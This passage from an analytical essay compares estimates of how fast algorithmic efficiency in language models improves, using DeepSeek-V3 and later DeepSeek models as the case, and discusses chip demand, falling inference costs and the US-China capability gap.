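V3 and R1 start their groups, so these lines do not compare them with anything earlier. They do show what happened next, and that is informative. If V3 had been a freak of efficiency, other developers should have needed a long time to undercut it. Instead, the compute needed for its score fell about sevenfold in less than nine months, close to the median rate for the whole dataset. The requirement in Llama's group fell more than ten times as fast, as we would expect if Llama was an inefficient model to start from. (A tiny model, EXAONE 4.0 1.2B, also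 makes that line steeper.)

Part of the fall in V3's group comes from the switch to reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer. This switch explains less of the fall in the other two groups, because R1 is itself a reasoning model.

V3 and R1 come first only because Scher excluded models without reasonably reliable compute estimates, including many of the leading closed models. OpenAI's o1, for example, came out before R1 and scored about as well. Leaving these models out could make the estimated rates either too high or too low. At 16.6× a year, the compute needed to reach a given score falls about fourfold in six months. If a closed model had reached V3's score six months before V3, the true decline would be steeper than Scher's line if that model had used more than four times V3's compute, and gentler if it had used less. If it had used less compute than V3, V3 would not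 have set the line.

Scher gave the example of o1, which, if included, would have replaced Grok 3 at the head of its group and probably made that decline less steep. But the estimate's main critic thought missing closed models would make progress look too slow more often than too fast.

This critic first argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers were widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for weak methods, so matching these models would be easier than matching GPT or Claude. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim but pointed out that this was a large change to come from two models.

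The next objection was that the method can't be reliable if its results range from 1.2× to 19,000× depending on the group and the filter. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any particular number, but replied that even the lower results were mostly above 3×. Another reader noted that Artificial Analysis had estimated some of the older models' scores rather than measured them. Scher found similar rates using only models released since July 2024.

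The critic also thought that newer models look better than they are, because developers tune them for popular tests and because test questions leak into training data. Scher accepted both points. They disagreed more about reasoning. Scher counted it as progress, just like the Transformer, while the critic worried that it moves some of the computation from training to use. In one of Scher's own examples, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outscored Qwen2.5 72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with one-eleventh of the training compute, but it wrote about seven times as many tokens. By the end of the exchange, the critic agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress.

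### Estimates from prices

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) worked around the missing compute figures by studying what it costs to use a model. They calculated the cost of completing a test by multiplying the number of tokens each model needed by the lowest market price, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell, among models that scored higher or cost less than earlier ones.

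The cost fell 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, and 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. To remove the effect of changing profit margins, the team looked only at open models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. The rates dropped to 4.6× and 4.7×. Dividing by the improvement in hardware left 3.2× and 3.3×, with 90 per cent intervals of roughly 1.5× to 7×.

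This is close to the 2024 figure for pre-training, but the two measure different things. A developer can lower running costs by training a smaller model for longer, which uses more training compute. The result also depends on including only the best models. With every open model included, the hardware-adjusted rate on GPQA was 0.85×, meaning no detectable improvement.

### A few changes that save more at larger scale

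These studies treat progress as accumulating over time. A team at MIT instead tried to identify the individual improvements behind it. The 2024 estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the team's paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reports how much of that gain they could reproduce.

The team trained small models and undid well-known improvements one at a time, such as newer ways to encode each token's position and newer rules for updating the parameters. Most produced a gain of less than 2×. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from the move to the Transformer, gives a predicted total of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9× because the improvements' effects partly overlap.

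The team found that the savings depended on scale. Before the Transformer, developers mostly used the *LSTM*, which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target for the loss, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating both trends to the compute levels of 2023 gives a saving of 352×. Correcting the balance between model size and training data, which developers did after 2022, gives a further 3.7×. Together, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could account for, measured on a log scale. The remaining changes contribute about 2.6×.

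This makes an annual rate hard to interpret. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines that developers adopt the Transformer in 2018 and change nothing else until 2025. If its advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as training runs get bigger, the usual methods would show tenfold progress since 2018, although nobody had invented anything in that time. A commenter replied that the data contain models of many sizes from each year, so a good statistical fit could in principle separate the effects of time and scale, but conceded that in practice the two are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

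The MIT experiments are also seriously limited, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and the team extended its curves by about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI, which mostly accepts the argument, calls this "heroically extrapolating".

V3 and Llama 3.1 405B are both Transformers, and Meta chose Llama's size using its own scaling experiments, so neither of the two big changes can explain much of the difference between the two models. If the rest of algorithmic progress amounted to 2.6× in eleven years, or about 1.09× a year, then any large saving by one recent Transformer over another is remarkable. Even the improvement from V2 to V3, roughly 2.3× in seven months, would be far above that rate.

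However, the study stops in mid-2023 and takes its 2× figure for mixture of experts from other papers. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, Moonshot, that the team had not tested, including latent attention and multi-token prediction. A co-author of the study replied that the team knew of several of these and thought them important, but that they fell outside the period it was trying to explain.

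### Better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Developers once trained models on raw web pages but now use heavily filtered text that resembles the tasks they want the models to do. Other models write much of this text. Developers also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

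Distillation shows how large such gains can be. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute to train. The 3 per cent figure counts only DistilBERT's own training, as measurements of catch-up progress usually do.

Byrnes points out that training data can explain high rates of progress on tests more easily than it can explain the 2024 estimate. The 2024 study measured how well models predict a fixed body of text, and exam-style training data helps little with that. This is a reason to expect the newer, test-based estimates to be higher even if nothing else has changed.

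Data may also explain large gaps between companies. The commenter who listed the untested techniques compared three families of models on HellaSwag, a common-sense test. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The commenter credited DeepMind's methods, but Byrnes thought data was just as likely an explanation, because DeepMind had about twenty times as much text from books. Either way, there had already been a tenfold gap between two developers, like the one between Llama and V3, in which the older model was more efficient.

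### Byrnes's case against 4× a year

Byrnes thinks the core technology has improved much less than Amodei's estimate of 4× a year suggests. He puts the total gain from better designs and training algorithms since 2018 at no more than about 10×, or 30 per cent a year, excluding the Transformer and changes in the balance between model size and training data. This total includes 2× to 3× from mixture of experts. Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5× after readers objected, and says he is not an expert in training language models.

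By contrast, 4× a year for seven years would be a gain of about 16,000×. Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity for useful arithmetic. It buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the share falls to 40 per cent. Its engineers then write better software that brings the share back to 60 per cent. Someone inside the company could call that a compute multiplier of 1.5, although an outsider would see only that the company has more chips and uses them as well as before. Counting both the new chips and the 1.5 would count the same gain twice. The same double counting happens when engineers adapt training to a new chip's low-precision arithmetic, since the chip's higher speed is already counted as a hardware improvement.

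Several of V3's techniques, including 8-bit training, fall into this category. A test measured in dollars would count them, but V3's elevenfold advantage over Llama is measured in operations and doesn't depend on them.

Some readers thought Byrnes had misread Amodei, who gave 4× as the rate "today" and cited 1.68× for the years before 2020. Byrnes replied that progress was unlikely to be much faster now that the easy improvements are gone. But laboratories have hired many more researchers since 2020, and Scher's results suggest that catch-up progress, at least, has sped up.

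Byrnes checked the argument against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600× less. Byrnes splits this saving into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better designs and training rules, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from data. The split is a guess, but the total follows from the two training costs. Excluding cheaper hardware, the saving is about 100× in seven years, or 1.9× a year, which is well below every test-based estimate for large models. That fits the finding that small training runs have gained less.

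### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3

In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho, who led both the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80 per cent range from 2× to 50×. Ho points out that V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at that rate its methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet V3 is still a Transformer, with a mixture of experts and different versions of attention and position encoding. Over the same period, the gain would be about 600× at 3× a year and about 37,000× at 6×.

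Ho offers two explanations, better data and changes that save more at larger scale, but is not convinced that either explains the numbers. The second can explain little of the gain here because GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest scale-dependent change came before the comparison starts. A better balance of model size and data contributes a factor of about 4, and Byrnes estimates that core improvements contribute at most 10, for a combined gain of at most about 40×. Data and post-training would have to supply the other 25,000×, which seems too much even for data as different as GPT-2's and V3's.

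A lower rate would make the puzzle easier. In the same essay, Ho cites gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU. Comparing the two models implies progress of only 2× to 5× a year. The 10× estimate may also be right for recent years but too high for earlier ones. Ho suspects that the growth of post-training has sped up progress, but there is too little public data on post-training compute to check.

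Ho also accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 study assumes every company's methods are equally good, which could bias the result badly in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

### Estimates from 2026

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption. They analyzed the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on one test, MMLU-Pro. Their regression split each model's score into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model.

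Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the rate was roughly 3.5× a year. For competition mathematics, the reduction was 11×, or between 4× and 5× a year.

The differences between developers were larger. Microsoft's models were 60 times as efficient as those of small developers, while DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. Training data probably explains much of Microsoft's figure, since its small Phi models are well known for being trained on synthetic text. Within a single company, after adjusting for compute and date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The main weakness of these estimates is that they rely on multiple-choice questions, which a developer can prepare a model for. DeepSeek's figure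 is also an average, so it may not describe V3.

The newest estimate pools older ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. The answer depends more on the rate of efficiency gains than on anything else in the model. Tadepalli gave half the weight to the price-based estimate of Gundlach and colleagues, because the question is how much work a fixed number of chips can do. The other half went in equal parts to the 2024 estimate, the nine-month halving time for image recognition, and the slow progress that the MIT team found outside the scale-dependent changes:

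½ × 1.17 + ⅙ × (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92) ≈ 0.92 log units a year, or 2.5×.

The range is 1.5× to 7.5×. The paper appeared in October 2026, but three of its four inputs use data that end in 2023 or earlier. It also leaves out Scher's estimate and the 6× from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, so it provides little evidence about whether progress has sped up since V3.

Other publications from 2026 give widely different rates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* cites 6×, and *The Closing Window*, which is about governments' ability to restrain AI, gives 3× to 60×. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists 3×, 3.5× and 10× and warns that compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. That uncertainty affects most of this research, since several of the estimates rely on Epoch AI's compute figures. Two of them also take their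 slope partly from Llama 3.1, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

### What each rate implies for V3

The most stable comparison for V3 is with GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier and took about 6.4 times as much compute. V3 is also the better model, and the *Rosetta Stone* scale can be used to adjust for that. If V3 was about as capable as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it is about 0.19 units above GPT-4. With *k* at 0.168, GPT-4's methods would have needed exp(0.19 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 3 times GPT-4's compute to match V3. V3's total saving is then about 6.4 × 3 ≈ 19×, or between 5× and 6× a year. The values of *k* from the separate Llama families give about 5× to 7× a year.

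| Annual rate | Source | Expected saving in 21 months | V3's actual saving of about 19× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | 5× | Ahead by a factor of 4 |
| 3.5× | Whitfill and colleagues; Mertens and colleagues | 9× | Ahead by a factor of 2 |
| 6× | *Rosetta Stone* paper | 23× | On trend |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 56× | Behind by a factor of 3 |
| 16× | Scher, median | 130× | Behind by a factor of 7 |
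| 60× | Scher, weighted average | 1,300× | Behind by a factor of 70 |

Differences of this size between models are common. If the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found follows a bell curve on a log scale, a typical model is a factor of about four away from the average for its developer and date. V3 is within that factor of the trend for any rate of progress between 2.5× and 10× a year. It looks efficient at the low end of that range and slightly inefficient at the high end.

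Scher's two rates are a poor standard for V3, which falls well behind both. They follow the model that reaches a given score with the least compute, usually a small model released long after the score was first achieved. DeepSeek was trying to match the best models of its time, not to reproduce GPT-4 with as little compute as possible. The trend line for GPT-4's own group implies that a developer could have matched GPT-4 in December 2024 with roughly 5 × 10²³ FLOP, about a seventh of what V3 used.

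## How forecasts changed and how predictions from early 2025 turned out

At the start of 2025, the usual estimate of algorithmic progress was 3× a year, from Ho and colleagues. Within about a year, two researchers who had relied on that estimate preferred much higher ones, though neither gives DeepSeek as the reason.

### Who changed a forecast

Aaron Scher assumed algorithmic progress of 3× a year before studying models released from 2023 to 2025. Afterwards, Scher's best guess for catch-up progress was 20× a year. Scher added that the 3× figure should have seemed too low even before the study, because it covers only pre-training.

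Anson Ho made a similar change in Epoch AI's 2026 essay, raising the estimated rate of progress for all training from 3× to 10× a year after collecting the newer estimates. The essay gives Ho's own views, not the organisation's. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, contained no later estimate of the overall rate.

Both researchers' new figures include post-training, so they partly measure something different from the old ones. Reasoning models alone could explain a move from 3× to 10×. Ho and Arden Berg found in 2025 that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient as earlier models on tests such as GPQA and MATH. A single tenfold gain, spread over two years, multiplies the annual rate by √10, or about 3.2, which would turn 3× into 9.5×. Ho does not make this calculation, and the gain is probably smaller on other kinds of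 test.

DeepSeek's models affected these updates mainly as data points. V3 or R1 is the first model in three of Scher's groups, but the compute needed to match GPT-4 also fell by 8.6× a year. Ho instead uses the rate to explain DeepSeek's progress, arguing that if software improves several times a year, it is "less of a mystery" that DeepSeek came close to o1 within months. People who discussed the rate in early 2025 did not revise it. Amodei put it at 4× a year and said V3 was expected, and Epoch AI kept the 3× estimate for pre-training in its essay on compute spending.

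Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities also depend on the rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI cites Ajeya Cotra's "bioanchors" model, which estimates how much compute such a system would need and when somebody could afford it. Its median date was originally around 2050. Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022, before DeepSeek existed, and her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s. Ho does not connect the later change with DeepSeek. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that the original date may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress.

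Forecasting sites and expert surveys are a poor way to isolate DeepSeek's effect. OpenAI announced o3 in the same month that DeepSeek released V3, so unless forecasters gave their reasons, we can't tell whether DeepSeek or o3 changed their forecasts that winter.

Ho lowered one other forecast, the likelihood that AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves faster and faster without more chips. A higher rate of algorithmic progress makes this more likely, but the MIT experiments suggest that much past progress came from a few changes that save more compute in larger training runs, and research alone cannot replace those runs. The MIT study prompted Ho's change, and its data end before V3.

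### Demand for chips

When Nvidia's shares fell in January 2025, many commentators argued that companies would buy fewer chips if they could train good models with less compute. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, replied by citing the *Jevons paradox*, the observation that people sometimes use more of a resource once they can use it more efficiently.

Epoch AI agreed that spending on chips would rise but thought the analogy with energy use was a bad argument for it. Most studies of modern energy use find that greater efficiency lowers total consumption, because the extra use it encourages cancels only part of the saving. The effect also varies by market, so evidence from energy doesn't show what will happen with AI. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while better fuel economy in cars mostly just saves drivers money.

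Epoch AI's own argument depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and other goods, which measures how readily buyers switch to AI when it becomes cheaper. In the standard economic model,

$$\frac{\text{spending on AI}}{\text{spending on other goods}} = c\,p^{\,1-\sigma}$$

Here *p* is the price of AI relative to other goods, σ is the elasticity and *c* is a constant. Suppose better methods cut the price to a third. If σ is 2, spending on AI triples relative to everything else. If σ is 0.5, it falls by about 42 per cent, and if σ is 1, it stays the same. The elasticity should be high for an AI system that can do an employee's job, because a company can move money from wages to compute, and low for a chatbot that everyone already has.

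The price of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1 per cent of GDP in 2000, then shrank relative to the economy, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold by early 2025, while training methods were improving quickly. This shows that better methods do not always reduce spending, but not that they caused the increase. Epoch AI expected the rise to continue only if AI kept gaining abilities that businesses would pay for. If progress stopped at the level of chatbots, it expected spending to fall.

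Patel and colleagues called the Jevons paradox "overhyped" but closer to the truth than the idea of a chip glut. They reported that demand for the new models was already affecting the price of H100s and H200s.

The investors who expected lower demand were wrong about the next two years. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure of a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Sales of computing power grew faster than revenue, because newer chips provide more computing power for the same money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly additions were about five times as large in autumn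 2026 as in early 2025.

These figures are consistent with an elasticity above 1, but they do not measure it, because models improved a great deal over the same period and companies might have bought more chips even if efficiency had not improved. Saturation also remains possible, since spending on ordinary computers grew for four decades before its share of the economy fell.

### Another fivefold fall in cost

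Patel and colleagues wrote on 31 January 2025 that nobody should be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of the year. They did not say whether they meant the cost of training a model or of running it.

Scher's data support the early 2025 predictions about training. The training compute needed to reach V3's score fell about sevenfold by September 2025, partly because of the switch to reasoning models.

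Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of running a model to reach a given score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13× a year, averaged across five tests in mathematics, science and games such as chess. Eleven months at that rate is about a tenfold fall, twice what Patel and colleagues suggested. But Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the calculation uses the cheapest way to reach each score at a given time. A customer gets the full saving only by switching to the cheapest adequate model whenever a new one appears.

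*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the market more broadly, with about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices per token fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, a factor of 2.1. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models' higher token use outweighed the lower price per token. The quality adjustment is uncertain. Leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changes the ranking of models, but it shifts the annual price change by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6.

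So a buyer who wanted a fixed level of performance and shopped around saw the fivefold fall in price, but the average buyer probably didn't. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1 in January 2025. In September 2026 it charged $0.60 for its newest model, V4.1-Flash, at off-peak times and $1.20 at peak times (Franzen 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). The listed price fell by a factor of only two to four in 20 months, though the newer model is far better.

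Amodei had predicted that US companies would soon match V3's costs by following the usual trend. This is hard to score because OpenAI and Anthropic still do not publish what their main models cost to train. A September 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's list offers some support. It concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, by focusing on post-training a smaller model. That shows OpenAI getting more from less compute, but not that it had matched DeepSeek's costs.

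### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek has released several models since R1. Their pre-training compute can be estimated with the usual rule of 6 × active parameters × tokens. The figures for V4 and V4.1 come from DeepSeek's reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Date of release or report | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
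| V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 37 billion | | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (Epoch AI's estimate) |
| V4-Flash | June 2026 | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4-Pro | June 2026 | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

(V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters for each token of a prompt and 16 billion for each token it writes. In training it has to predict every token, so the larger number is the right one here.)

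V3.2 did not repeat V3's jump in pre-training. Before post-training, it scored 60.5 on MATH, 62.8 on HumanEval and 90.4 on C-Eval, while V3 had scored 61.6, 65.2 and 90.1. After post-training, however, V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index that Scher used, compared with between 30 and 35 for V3. Since the base models were about equal, nearly all of that improvement must have come from post-training, whose compute the table leaves out. The estimated gain in efficiency would therefore be huge if based on index scores but very small if based on pre-training.

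V4-Flash was a modest advance. Its base model beats V3.2's on 17 of the 24 tests in *DeepSeek-V4*, mostly tests of knowledge. It loses on six, including MATH and a programming test where it trails by seven points, and DeepSeek counts the remaining test as a tie. V4-Flash also took about a quarter less pre-training compute than V3.

Comparing V4-Flash with the larger V4-Pro gives a rough way to convert the better scores into compute. V4-Pro used 3.9 times as much compute as V4-Flash and scored 5.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro. V4-Flash scored 2.8 points higher than V3.2, so its advantage corresponds to about 3.9^(2.8 ÷ 5.2) ≈ 2.1 times as much compute. Combined with V4-Flash's lower compute, that is equivalent to a 2.7-fold reduction in compute over V3 in 18 months, or about 2× a year. Other tests would give different estimates, and on MATH there would be no gain in quality.

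This probably understates how much DeepSeek's methods improved, because V4-Flash was not designed to minimise training compute. DeepSeek trained it on about 2,500 tokens per active parameter, compared with 400 for V3. Training a small model on that much data takes more compute than necessary to reach a given quality, but the resulting model needs less compute to run.

V4.1-Flash comes closest to repeating V3's efficiency gain. DeepSeek reports that its base model is about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5 to 10 per cent better on tests DeepSeek had held back. It took 2.2 times less compute than V4-Pro, and the two reports are three months apart. V3 had improved on V2 by a similar factor, roughly 2.3, in seven months. DeepSeek partly credits better training data. It also writes that the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and that all the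 important changes to post-training were in the data. This supports Millidge's argument about the importance of data.

No later comparison shows a difference as large as the elevenfold one between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, but much of that difference came from using Llama as the baseline. Compared with DeepSeek's earlier work, the later models show continued progress at an uneven pace.

The cost of running the models has fallen more clearly. For a text of a million tokens, V4-Flash needs 10 per cent of the operations V3.2 needs for each new token, and 7 per cent of the memory for its key-value cache. In V4.1-Flash, the part of the cache that grows with the text takes 890 bytes per token, about one-eightieth of V3's 70 kilobytes. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* (2026) cites an unnamed research firm, which found that running benchmark tests on V4-Flash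 cost less than a hundredth as much as on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's price includes its profit margin, however, and Fable 5 is much more capable than V4-Flash, which is a small model.

DeepSeek has also dropped some of the methods that made V3 well known. V4 no longer limits each token to experts on a few servers, and DeepSeek left multi-token prediction out of V4.1-Flash's main training run. DeepSeek trained a separate module afterwards to speed up text generation, so the method seems to have stayed useful for lowering running costs longer than for training.

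### A forecast about matching V3.2

Scher used the 20× estimate to forecast that by 29 September 2026, a year after V3.2-Exp came out, the least training compute used by any model scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The critic who had questioned Scher's method declined to bet, because settling a bet takes time, but also made a forecast.

| | Central forecast | 80 per cent interval | Fall from V3.2-Exp |
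|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Critic | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

The two forecasts are nearly the same, despite the disagreement about method. A model with 3 billion active parameters would meet Scher's forecast if it were trained on about 10.6 trillion tokens.

The forecast has no clear result yet. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so a score of 65 now is not comparable to a 65 in 2025. A fair check would be to run the old tests on small models from 2026, or to look for small models that match V3.2-Exp on the same tests.

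DeepSeek's own models give only an upper limit on the training compute needed to match V3.2-Exp. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash in its highest reasoning mode is comparable to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on reasoning tests, so it almost certainly matches V3.2-Exp. It was trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is above both intervals and 13 times Scher's central forecast. But the forecast is for whichever developer's model reaches this level with the least training compute, and in Scher's data that model is often much smaller.

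It has also become harder to define training compute. Scher counted only pre-training and assumed that post-training usually used less than a tenth as much compute. To make the V4 models, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning and then trained a single model to imitate them. Counting only pre-training would leave out all of that work. A small model trained to imitate larger ones could also meet the forecast while depending on far more compute than its own total includes.

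### The gap between the United States and China

Amodei expected the difference in chips between the US and China to grow, and in absolute terms it almost certainly has. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10 per cent to China. If those shares stayed roughly constant while yearly additions more than doubled, the gap in capacity also more than doubled each year. The shares cover the whole period, so they do not show whether China's proportion rose or fell after 2024.

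On public tests, by contrast, the capability gap narrowed. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) relays an October report from Bloomberg Intelligence, which compared scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions and puzzles. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 15 per cent early in the year, about 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent after the release of V4.1-Flash, which scored 81.1 against 83.4 for a model from Anthropic. 박's *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis index in late October, three points behind the leading American model.

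A gap of a few points is hard to convert into time. When the best models score above 80 out of 100, a better one has less room to show its advantage. *DeepSeek-V4* estimated, based on reasoning tests, that DeepSeek trailed the leading models by about three to six months, but the leaked minutes of Liang's meeting with investors put the lag at 12 to 18 months. Both figures may be slanted, since Liang was raising money and a technical report is partly promotional.

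The tests also leave out some of what the best models can do. DeepSeek admits in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that a gap remains on long scientific tasks that require expert knowledge and on work with images. The early outside tests that Franzen describes suggested good performance for the price but no clear lead in ability. American models have also improved. In mid-September, the highest score on Epoch AI's capability scale was 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, so the American lead may already be wider than when Bloomberg Intelligence measured it.

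Patel and colleagues predicted in January 2025 that followers would take longer to catch up as companies learned to spend more on reasoning models. DeepSeek took four months to match o1. The delay has hardly changed by DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six months, but has at least tripled by Liang's.
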